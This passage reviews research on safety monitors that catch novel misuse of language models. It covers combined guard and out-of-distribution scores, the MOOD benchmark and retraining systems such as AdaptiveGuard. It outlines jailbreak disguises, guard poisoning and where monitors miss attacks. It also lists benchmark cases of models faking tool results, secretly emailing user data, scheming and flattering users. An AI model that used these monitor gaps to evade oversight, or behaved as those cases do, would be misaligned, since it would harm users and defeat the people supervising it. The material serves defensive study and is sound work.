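An ordinary-looking request may produce an answer that is easier to recognise as harmful than the request itself. The detector PROOD (Tint, 2025) scores the prompt and the model's response together, and uses synthetic examples to separate several classes of input. It outperformed earlier out-of-distribution detectors on three benchmarks, including AdvBench and OR-Bench. The largest improvement in F1 was from 0.871 to 0.934.

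Reading the response helps the detector most when a prompt hides its purpose. It helps less with the fake bank message, because a convincing fake looks like a real message. The model also has to write at least part of an answer before the detector can read it. Relying on synthetic examples brings back some of the problem T3 was meant to avoid.

### Limiting what a model can answer

Safe use is much easier to describe when it is narrow. Ganguly and colleagues used maths problems as the safe examples and subjects such as cooking and philosophy as the unfamiliar ones, and nearly every detector did extremely well.

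A narrow service can also have a mathematical guarantee. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, call a model domain-certified if no prompt can raise the probability of any particular forbidden answer above a fixed limit. Their method, VALID, combines a general language model L with a guide model G trained only on text from the permitted subject. L proposes an answer y to a prompt x, and G assigns the answer a probability without seeing the prompt. The system accepts the answer if

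log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ c × N

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and c is a chosen limit per token. Otherwise L tries again, up to R times in total, after which the system declines to answer.

An accepted answer has a probability under L of at most 2^(cN) × G(y), and the system makes at most R attempts. The probability that it gives the answer is therefore at most

2^(cN) × R × G(y)

The prompt does not appear in this bound, so no jailbreak can raise it. Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.01 under G. With c = 2 and R = 5, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻²⁸. If each token instead has probability 0.25, as might happen in an answer on the permitted subject, the bound is about 5 and has no effect, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

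The guarantee covers each exact answer separately. If there were 10²⁰ ways to word the off-topic answer, each with the same bound, their combined probability could be as high as 5 × 10⁻⁸. There are too many forbidden answers to count, so Emde and colleagues certify a model against a finite set of examples.

VALID also restricts only the subject of an answer, so it can allow harmful answers on permitted subjects. With a guide trained on medical text, a health chatbot could almost certainly never give tax advice but still explain how to misuse a medicine. A general-purpose assistant is allowed to discuss nearly everything, so its guide would have to assign reasonable probabilities to many more answers, and the bound would exclude far less.

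## Combining a misuse score with an unfamiliarity score

An OOD score cannot distinguish a new attack from a harmless recipe in Welsh, because both are unfamiliar. A misuse score might, if the classifier gives the attack even a slightly higher harm probability than the recipe. Developers can therefore use both scores, and how they combine them affects which requests the system flags.

### Either alarm, or one sum

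The simplest rule flags a request if either score passes its own threshold. It catches everything either detector would catch alone, but it also produces the false alarms of both. If each threshold flags 1% of harmless requests, the combined rate lies between 1%, when both detectors flag the same requests, and 2%, when they never do. To keep the combined rate from exceeding 1%, an operator could allow each detector 0.5%, but each would then catch less.

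*GLiGuard* (2026) shows this trade-off with two misuse scores, using a second harm classifier that could overrule a guard's "safe" verdict. F1 rose from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but fell from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe. Adding a jailbreak detector as a further override increased the drop on the moderation dataset to 6.1 points.

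The other rule adds the scores and applies one threshold to the result:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_OOD(x)

The weight λ sets how much the unfamiliarity score counts. It also corrects for the two scores' different scales, since a Mahalanobis distance may be 60 when the guard's logit is −5. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses a weighted average instead of the either-alarm rule to avoid adding up false positives, although both of its scores measure harm rather than unfamiliarity.

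The table below uses invented numbers to compare the two rules. For familiar safe requests, the logits average −5 with a standard deviation of 1.25, and the distances average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. Both are normally distributed and independent of each other. The thresholds in the last row flag 1% of these requests in total, with each detector flagging 0.5% under the either-alarm rule.

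| | Guard logit | Distance | Sum, λ = 0.05 | Sum, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar safe request | −5 | 60 | −2 | 1 |
| Novel harmful request | −2.5 | 72 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Harmless request in an unseen language | −5 | 105 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Threshold | −1.8 | 73 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The either-alarm rule misses the harmful unfamiliar request, which falls just below both thresholds, and flags the harmless one, which is far above the distance threshold. The sum with λ = 0.05 classifies all three requests correctly, because the harmful request is moderately high on both scores. With λ = 0.1, the sum also flags the harmless request and ranks it above the harmful one. An operator who had never seen such requests could not know that 0.05 was the better choice.

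The sum can also do worse than the either-alarm rule. A harmful request with a logit of −1.5 and a distance of 50 would trigger the guard's own alarm, but with λ = 0.1 its sum is only 3.5, which is below the threshold because the request's wording is very ordinary.

Both rules need thresholds that keep the false positive rate on new traffic at or below the chosen limit. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to use validation data to set such a threshold so that the rate stays within that limit with a stated probability. For example, an operator who sets the threshold at the highest score among 230 safe examples has a 90% chance of a false positive rate of at most 1%.

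*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) combines several detectors by first converting each score into a p-value, roughly the share of safe calibration examples that look at least as unusual. Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard procedure for combining p-values, would then flag a request if either p-value is at most 0.5% or both are at most 1%. If the two scores are independent, this keeps the total false-alarm rate at 1%. The guarantee applies only to traffic that resembles the calibration examples, so it doesn't limit false alarms on unfamiliar traffic, such as requests in Welsh.

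### What the best weight depends on

There is a theoretical case for adding the scores. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, asked when a classifier should decline to give a label, if someone knew exactly how familiar and unfamiliar inputs were distributed. The best rule is to decline when

r(x) + k × (π / (1 − π)) × g(x) > c

Here r(x) is the expected penalty for the classifier's errors on a familiar input like x, and g(x) is how common x is among unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones. π is the share of traffic that is unfamiliar. The penalty for declining a familiar input is c, and the penalty for labelling an unfamiliar input is k higher than the penalty for declining it.

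Suppose the loss from a wrong label is 1, c is 0.2, k is 2 and 1% of traffic is unfamiliar. The weight on g is then about 0.02. If a request has a 5% chance of being mislabeled and is four times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, its score is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. This is below c, so the classifier labels it. If the unfamiliar share of traffic doubles, the weight rises to 0.04 and the score to 0.21, which is above c, so the classifier declines. The right weight therefore varies between services and can change over time within one service.

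The ratio g(x) is the ideal OOD score described earlier, which nobody can compute for novel misuse. A sum that uses Mahalanobis distance or perplexity in place of g(x) matches the best rule only in form.

Franc and colleagues tested the idea on images, where it helped slightly. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, they tuned each method to accept 80% of familiar pictures. The error rate on the accepted ones was 0.676% with confidence alone, 0.665% with neighbour distance alone and 0.652% with both. They report that combined scores did best on every measure, but in their own results a single-score method was better at telling handwritten digits from pictures of clothing, with an AUROC of 0.985 against 0.976 for the better combination.

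The theory also assumes that declining an unfamiliar input is the right outcome, but declining the Welsh recipe would be wrong. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) lets the user choose how much weight to give unfamiliarity relative to difficulty, but neither is evidence of harm.

### A benchmark with restricted training data

MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution, tests the weighted sum on language models. The benchmark dates from May 2026. Companies train commercial guard models on so much safety data that outsiders can rarely find a failure that is truly new to them. The MOOD team therefore trained its own guards on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure outside that set:

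- **Jailbreaks.** The user disguises a harmful request, for instance by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet or presenting it as fiction, and the model answers.
- **Missing tools.** The model pretends that a software tool worked. In one example, it announces a new playlist after the tool returned an error.
- **Hidden tool calls.** The model secretly uses a tool for something else. Asked whether 17 is prime, it emails the user's data to someone.
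- **Insecure code.** The model writes code with a security hole.
- **Scheming.** The model's reasoning reveals a harmful goal, which its answer then serves.
- **Extreme sycophancy.** The model flatters the user far beyond normal encouragement.
- **Controlling.** The model gives advice that subtly harms the user.

Only the jailbreak set tests misuse by users. The other six test bad behaviour by the model, often in reply to an ordinary question, so the average over all sets is weak evidence about misuse classifiers. Even the jailbreak set mainly tests new ways to disguise a harmful request, and does not test whether a guard can recognise a new kind of harm that a user requests in plain words.

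To check for leakage, the team had a language model compare conversations with a description of each failure. Between 92.8% and 100% of each test set matched its description. In the guards' training data, 7.8% of conversations matched the description for controlling, 2.9% matched the one for jailbreaks, and at most 1.4% matched each of the others. The team attributes most of these training-data matches to mistakes by the judging model. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so a detector could not succeed on those features alone. The team did not check the web text used to pretrain the underlying models, which probably included letter ciphers and insecure code.

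The guards were fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For perplexity, the team fine-tuned another copy of the model on safe conversations only. For Mahalanobis distance, the team measured how far the guard's activations at the last token were from its activations on safe training conversations. When the team used both detectors, it put their scores on a common scale and averaged them.

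Each threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The team then chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations at that threshold. They did not use the seven new failures to choose λ, so the test stayed fair. They also did not use harmless unfamiliar conversations, so λ could be too large for those. In the invented example, the same procedure would select 0.1 over 0.05 if both caught the same number of known harms.

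### Results for Gemma 2 9B

The table gives the recall of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 guard, with and without the detectors.

| Test set | Guard alone | Five guards | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
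| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Recall rose most on jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 70.0%. It stayed close to zero on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception, whatever the team added. The averages include the familiar harms. On the seven new sets alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

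The improvement was smaller at stricter thresholds. Adding both detectors raised average recall from 33.7% to 35.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and from 44.1% to 50.2% at 2%. The published figures don't agree exactly at the 1% setting, where this comparison gives 44.8% instead of 45.7%. Anthropic's target of refusing 0.1% of ordinary conversations is stricter than any setting in the test, and the gain there might be smaller still.

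The ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than one guard. The team took the highest of the five scores, hoping that at least one guard would give a high score to an unfamiliar conversation, but the scores were highly correlated. Measuring disagreement between the guards directly might still work, but the team did not try it.

It also prompted an ordinary instruction-following model for its certainty that a conversation was acceptable. Adding this uncertainty to the guard's score gave an average recall of 41.2%, lower than with either of the other detectors.

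### Which detector helps where

The MOOD team attributes perplexity's results to its averaging over tokens. A flattering answer contains many improbable words, so its perplexity is high, and perplexity raised recall on sycophancy by 8.7 percentage points. In one example of tool deception, the user asks for a pizza and the model calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens in that example are odd, and the ordinary ones outweigh them in the average.

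To explain Mahalanobis distance, the team plotted the activations of its largest Qwen2.5 guard in two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near that line, and adding the distance helped relatively little with them. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from it and had much larger relative gains. But recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative gain, while recall on jailbreaks rose by 22 percentage points. The plot may show why the distance has some effect on insecure code, but not why the effect is so small.

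A possible reason is that the guard's features differ little between secure and insecure code. The MOOD team notes that a model can lose distinctions its training does not require, much as Li and colleagues argued for image classifiers. However, the team got better results with features from the fine-tuned guard than with features from a model not fine-tuned on harm labels, the opposite of what that argument implies. Average recall was 44.8% with activations from the guard and 39.4% with last-token activations from the original Gemma 2 9B, which was hardly above the guard alone.

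The guard's activations may do better because the unfamiliarity score measures distance only from safe conversations. A conversation far towards the unsafe end of the line is also far from the safe ones, so the score may partly measure harm. If so, some of the improvement comes from measuring harm in the guard's activations in a second way rather than from detecting novelty.

### Larger guards and more varied data

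The MOOD team also compared adding detectors with using a larger guard. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard with no detectors. Running a second small model for perplexity still takes far less compute than running the 32-billion-parameter guard.

The comparison doesn't hold for Gemma 2. The 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors reached 34.8%, well below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard alone. Adding both detectors to the 27-billion-parameter guard raised its average only to 40.8%. The team suspects that the training settings, which it kept the same for all sizes, did not suit that model.

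Another alternative is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. For each test set, the team trained a new guard with the other six sets added to its training data. The table shows the effect on jailbreaks, the set closest to user misuse.

| Underlying model | Guard alone | With both detectors | Guard trained on the six other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.4% | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
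| Gemma 2 27B | 49.5% | 51.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.4% | 35.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 43.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.0% | 58.0% | 63.3% |

More varied data helped five of the six guards recognise jailbreaks, though none of the added conversations came from the jailbreak set. For two guards, the added data helped slightly more than the detectors did. On scheming, it raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard from 37.1% to 81.6%, compared with 51.4% when the guard used both detectors.

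The team nevertheless concludes that varied data does not reliably solve the problem. Some of the new sets resemble each other, so a gain may come from one similar set rather than variety. To separate the two effects, the team trained six guards, each on one additional set, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. On jailbreaks, the six 9-billion-parameter Gemma guards together caught 68.6%, while the single guard trained on everything caught 61.2%.

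That comparison uses the either-alarm rule, which favours the six guards. Each had a 1% false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. At equal false positive rates, the single guard would compare better, and the benefit of variety may be larger than the team suggests. The MOOD results also do not show the effect of combining varied data with OOD detectors.

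### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The MOOD team tested benign novelty on harmless conversations translated into Swahili, with Gemma 2 9B and the same thresholds as before.

| Method | Average recall | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

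The guard alone made no false alarms in Swahili, but adding Mahalanobis distance made it flag almost everything. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that developers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches, not by how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. Mahalanobis distance could not help by that measure in Swahili, because the guard had already classified every conversation correctly.

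Perplexity provided most of the gain in average recall that Mahalanobis distance did, with about a ninth of the false alarms. An operator who expects inputs in many languages might therefore prefer perplexity, even though Mahalanobis distance caught slightly more jailbreaks.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance detector's data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average recall. So few examples can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the data. Suppose 10,000 familiar conversations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie at 100, so their distance is 100. Adding 20 Swahili examples raises the standard deviation to about 4.6, which reduces the distance to about 22.

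The MOOD team takes this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. This is largely true for Swahili, although 7.6% is still more than seven times the rate on familiar conversations. But developers must first know which kind of harmless input is missing. A public service receives requests in many languages and in unfamiliar formats, lengths and subjects. A test on one language doesn't show how many separate corrections these would need, or whether 20 examples would be enough for each.

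Each correction may also cause the classifier to miss some attacks. In the example above, a harmful request in Swahili would also be closer to the familiar data, because the added examples widen its spread in the direction of Swahili text. The test could not detect this because the Swahili set contained only harmless conversations. It also did not measure recall after a developer has added dozens of languages and formats.

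### New misuse by users

Only one MOOD set concerns misuse by users, so results from other systems matter here. AdaptiveGuard, from Yang and colleagues, runs a classifier and a Mahalanobis detector side by side. The classifier blocks what it classifies as unsafe, and an OOD flag from the detector triggers an update of the guard. The detector caught 95.5% of jailbreaks that were new to it, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. Unlike the MOOD guards, it had trained on other jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input, which gave it some information about what to detect.

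AdaptiveGuard did much worse on misuse that was new in content. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested it on six threats that got past a commercial guardrail made by Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Three were jailbreak styles, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were kinds of harm the guardrail had not learned. The detector flagged nothing in two of the new kinds of harm, misinformation about territorial sovereignty and misinformation that could cause physical injury. On the other four threats, it flagged only 20–60% of the examples. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor and were comparing AdaptiveGuard with their own system, so an independent test would be useful.

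Ming and colleagues attribute the two complete failures to ordinary wording. A weighted sum with the same detector would probably fail too. If a harmful request has a normal distance, the unfamiliarity term adds no more to its score than to a familiar safe request's, and the decision depends on the guard that already missed it. Ming and colleagues propose comparing requests by meaning instead, using general-purpose embeddings and the average distance to the ten nearest training examples. Requests on new subjects might then stand out even in plain words, whether they are harmful or harmless.

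## What happens after an input is flagged

An OOD flag may mark a new attack or a harmless request, such as one for a recipe in Welsh, so its value depends on what the system does next. The table lists five possible responses and how each affects the two kinds of request.

| Response | If the request is harmless | If the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | The user gets no answer | The attack fails |
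| Answer cautiously | The user may get less detail | The attacker may get less help |
| Run a stronger classifier | The answer takes slightly longer | The attack fails if the classifier recognises it |
| Send it to human review | A reviewer spends time on it and reads a private conversation | A reviewer may recognise new misuse, often after the model has answered |
| Store it for retraining | With a wrong label, the guard learns to block similar requests | With the right label, the guard may stop later attacks of the same kind |

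A high misuse score can justify blocking an input because it is evidence of harm. An OOD flag indicates only that the misuse score may be unreliable, so it is better to get a second opinion from a stronger classifier or a person. Blocking on an OOD flag alone makes more sense for a narrow service, such as a toll-road company's assistant, because the company loses little when the assistant declines a question unlike anything its customers normally ask.

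A cautious answer is almost as useful to the Welsh user as a normal one, because a soup recipe contains nothing that a cautious model would leave out. Caution also does little against the fake bank message unless the model detects what is harmful about it. A service can combine responses, for instance by answering at once and storing the request for review, which lets the first attack succeed but may prevent later ones.

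### Ten thousand flags for 45 attacks

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are novel misuse. Its detector has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%, about the same as the best combination for Gemma 2 9B in the MOOD benchmark. The detector raises 45 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so about one flag in 223 is correct.

If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, a day's flags take 335 hours to review, or a full working day for 42 people. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0045% for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall.

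Harmless but unfamiliar requests would add more false flags. If 2% of the service's traffic were flagged as often as the Swahili conversations in the MOOD test, that 2% alone would add almost 20,000 a day.

### What a second check changes

A second classifier that reads only the flagged requests can remove most of the false flags. If the two classifiers make independent errors, their recalls multiply together, as do their false positive rates, as *Agentic Security* (2026) explains in a discussion of automated security testing. The table applies this to the million requests, using invented rates for the second classifier.

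| First stage | Second check, on flagged requests | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% recall, 1% FPR | None | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 45% recall, 1% FPR | 80% recall, 1% FPR | 36 | 100 | 26% |
| 45% recall, 1% FPR | 40% recall, 10% FPR | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 65% recall, 5% FPR | 80% recall, 1% FPR | 52 | 500 | 9.4% |

In the second row, human review takes under five hours a day instead of 335. But the second check doesn't run on the 55 attacks that the first stage missed. In the last row, the first threshold is looser to catch more of them, which means running the second check on about 50,000 requests.

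The third row is probably more realistic than the second. A stronger classifier trained on the same known harms may fail on the same novel ones, and the harmless requests that reach it are unusual, so they are harder to classify. *Agentic Security* shows that a second stage adds nothing if it repeats every mistake of the first. The paper recommends a second stage that uses a different model or a different kind of evidence.

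In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, a small guard model read every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The small model still accounted for about 77% of the computation. Replacing it with a probe, along with the other changes in the final system, cut total computation to about an eighth. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a guard model's than two guard models' scores were with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a guard model worked better than combining two guard models.

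At the rates in the December 2025 trial, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. Both figures count real attacks and false alarms together, so neither measures how much novel misuse the system found.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first classifier only determines whether a conversation is about biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines the conversations that are. An unfamiliarity score could also serve as a first stage, selecting inputs for closer examination without measuring whether they are harmful.

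*Escalate or Close* (2026) tested a first stage of this kind on attacks against websites, not on misuse of AI models. A set of rules, built without any examples of attacks, gave each web request an anomaly score and forwarded the top 20% to a language model. The rules and the model together caught at least 89% of the attacks in every family that the model had not trained on. On a set of recent attacks, they caught 73%, compared with 98% when the model read every request. They caught only 29% of attacks that bypassed a login, because the rules scored most of these zero, the same as most harmless traffic.

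### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

A second check can use different evidence by testing whether a suspected jailbreak works. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called active monitoring. It starts when a moderation classifier judges the model's answer harmful. A language model then separates the disguise from the request inside it, and the system tries the same disguise on ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system treats the disguise as a jailbreak.

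At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of automatically generated attack absent from their data. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful ones, while a classifier they trained on jailbreaks caught 10% and 14%. The test works on unfamiliar wording because it depends on the disguise's effect. It can't detect a jailbreak that works for only one request, and it would not help with a new kind of harm, because the moderation classifier must first classify the answer as harmful.

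### AdaptiveGuard

Once a service has identified a new attack, it can retrain its guard to recognise similar ones. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed using a language model to write variants of a few observed jailbreaks, then fine-tuning the guard on those variants. In its tests, this substantially reduced the success of both the observed jailbreaks and unfamiliar ones, but refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

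AdaptiveGuard uses an OOD flag to start the retraining. Yang and colleagues built it on GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, and trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in plain language. They also used 17,176 jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar input. The training loss gives equal weight to the usual cross-entropy and to an energy term:

L_OOD = mean of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

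Here x is a plain prompt, x′ is a jailbreak and E is the energy. The term penalises plain prompts with energy above m_in and jailbreaks with energy below m_out. If m_in is −8 and m_out is −4, a plain prompt with an energy of −7 adds a penalty of 1 to the average for plain prompts, and a jailbreak with an energy of −6 adds a penalty of 4 to the average for jailbreaks.

Energy only shapes the model's features during training. In use, the detector flags a prompt if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts. On 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 plain prompts, this detector had an F1 of 96.1%, the best among the four detectors and three thresholds that Yang and colleagues tried.

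It isn't clear how unfamiliar those jailbreaks were. They came from ten known methods, some of them templates shared online since 2023. The training collection may have contained similar templates, and Yang and colleagues report no check for overlap. The plain training prompts were also all under 100 characters, whereas a jailbreak template can run to several paragraphs, so the detector may partly have learned to flag long prompts. Harmless prompts in an unfamiliar form could have revealed this, but the test included none. The detector did far worse on the six threats from Sangfor.

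The F1 score also comes from a test in which more than half of the prompts were attacks. The published recall and precision imply about 33 false flags among the 954 plain prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold was meant to flag 1%. At these rates, the service with a million requests would get about 96 true flags and 35,000 false ones.

Yang and colleagues measured how quickly the guard learns by holding out 50 prompts from each attack and training on the rest, one prompt per step. Each LoRA update took 0.6 seconds. AdaptiveGuard reached its best recall on the held-out prompts after a median of two steps (range 2 to 38). Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. The held-out prompts used the same disguise as the training prompts, so two examples could be enough to learn a template. Encoded prompts and prompts translated into Zulu took longer.

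After the updates, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 of 85% on the 954 plain prompts, and the larger Llama Guard had 80%. Two thirds of these prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged all of them would also score 80% if F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive label. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how often the guards raise false alarms.

Yang and colleagues don't say who would label the flagged prompts. Their experiments updated the guard only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, so every label was right. In the earlier example, a service that labelled every flagged request as unsafe without review would train its guard on 45 correct labels and 9,999 wrong ones.

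### A production system that reviews clusters

Ming and colleagues object that a detector like AdaptiveGuard's never triggers an update for harmful content that looks like ordinary traffic. Their system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails, has been the main way of updating Sangfor's guardrail since April 2026. It scores each request by the neighbour distance described earlier and keeps the request if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples.

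The system then groups similar requests and sends a group to Sangfor's security team only when it contains at least 30 requests. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic or noise. Reviewing groups takes much less work than reviewing 10,000 separate flags, but the 30-request minimum can delay the discovery of rare misuse. If the 45 true flags in the example were spread evenly over three kinds of harm, no group would reach 30 on the first day.

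After the team confirms a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new kind of harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones. If the harmful ones give gambling advice, for instance, the harmless ones discourage gambling, so a guard that flags every mention of gambling will misclassify them. The system keeps all the examples that the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. It then trains a new guard on these and the data from all earlier rounds. It releases the new guard if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

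The table gives F1 scores for six threats. For the four that triggered AdaptiveGuard's detector, Ming and colleagues gave AdaptiveGuard all the training examples, not just those it had flagged.

| Threat | Sangfor's original guard | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor's guard after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
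| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6% | 18.8% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0% | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 86.4% | 98.2% |

The improvement on role-play came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The original guard already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. Training on both harmful and harmless examples reduced the false alarm rate to 1.7%. Storing only harmful role-play for retraining would probably have increased false alarms.

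A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's earlier manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to the security team. F1 on six general benchmarks stayed almost the same or rose by up to three points.

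These results measure what happens after people have confirmed a threat, not how well the distance score finds one. Ming and colleagues say they learn about new kinds of harm mainly from customer reports. They consider automatic detection of new jailbreak styles unreliable, and the security team collects examples from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. The evidence therefore supports the retraining method much better than it supports using unfamiliarity to trigger retraining.

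The vendor also produced these results itself, mostly with test prompts from its own customers' traffic. The final guard still had an F1 of 92–97% on versions of the three jailbreak styles reproduced from published research, but the three new kinds of harm had no such independent test. What counts as harm also depends on local rules, and Sangfor's categories include damage to the country's reputation, which many services elsewhere would not treat as misuse.

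### Wrong labels and planted inputs

Human labels are expensive, so Piet and colleagues tested whether a classifier could label its own training data. They used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. People labelled the first month's prompts. Every week after that, the classifier labelled the new prompts and was retrained on them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its recall was 99.7%, the same as when it was retrained each week on human labels. Without retraining, recall was 95.8%.

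This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the classifier labelled each new week's data almost entirely correctly. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 99.8% when people kept labelling new data. When people labelled only the first week, recall was 97.5% if the classifier was retrained on its own labels and 98.0% if it was not retrained. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, retraining on its own labels raised recall from 95.5% to 97.3%.

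A classifier's own labels are least reliable for novel misuse. If it gives the fake bank message a harm probability of 0.03, the message enters the training data as harmless, and retraining makes the mistake harder to correct. Storing only the doubtful cases doesn't solve this. When Piet and colleagues retrained on just the half of the data the classifier was least certain about, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the result with no retraining.

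Attackers can also plant inputs in a guard's training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) showed that poisoning 1% of this data could make a guard flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request.

Ming and colleagues require human confirmation before each round partly to make such poisoning harder. Their system also trains every new guard from the same base model, so the team can discard a bad batch and retrain without it, but only if someone notices the problem. A guard that had learned to block one narrow subject could pass all of Sangfor's release tests if none contained harmless requests on that subject.

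## How to test a classifier on misuse it has not seen

Sangfor's release tests check each new guard on threats that its training data already cover. Testing a guard on misuse it has not seen is harder, because a request can be new in its wording, its harm or its setting, and a guard may handle one kind of novelty but fail on another.

The fake bank message from earlier can be new to a classifier in three ways. Its wording is new if the training data include plenty of bank fraud but this user asks for the message as a scene in a novel. The harm is new if the training data include no fraud at all. The setting is new if the user instructs an agent, a model that acts through software tools, and the only sign of fraud is a line in the agent's log showing that it texted a list of strangers.

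### New settings

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, divide unfamiliar inputs into five types:

- Family-unseen inputs are of a kind absent from training, such as agent logs for a guard that trained only on prompts and answers.
- Schema-unseen inputs are of a familiar kind in a new format, such as agent logs from different software.
- Policy-unseen inputs come with a rule that the guard must apply but did not train on.
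- Composition-unseen inputs combine familiar elements in a new way.
- Content-unseen inputs have a familiar form but involve a new subject, tool or kind of violation.

The first four types are new settings, and the last covers new harms. There is no separate type for familiar requests disguised in a new way.

To prepare a guard for new settings, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. A language model rewrote each one as a conversation, as the log of one agent and as the log of several agents working together. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B on all the versions. One part of the loss pulls the guard's representations of the same case together. Another part is a form of confidence smoothing:

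L_cal = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

Here c is the guard's confidence on one version of a case, and r is the probability it gives the correct label on another version. If c is 0.95 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.018. If the two values are swapped, the penalty is 0.009, because Pham and colleagues consider overconfidence the worse error. If the guard is 95% sure of the wrong label on one version and 95% sure of the right label on the other, c equals r and the penalty is zero, so only the ordinary cross-entropy corrects that mistake.

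The table compares the original guard with the retrained one, UniGuard-0.6B, on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What is new | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Format of the agent logs | 9.8% → 66.4% | 0.492 → 0.079 |
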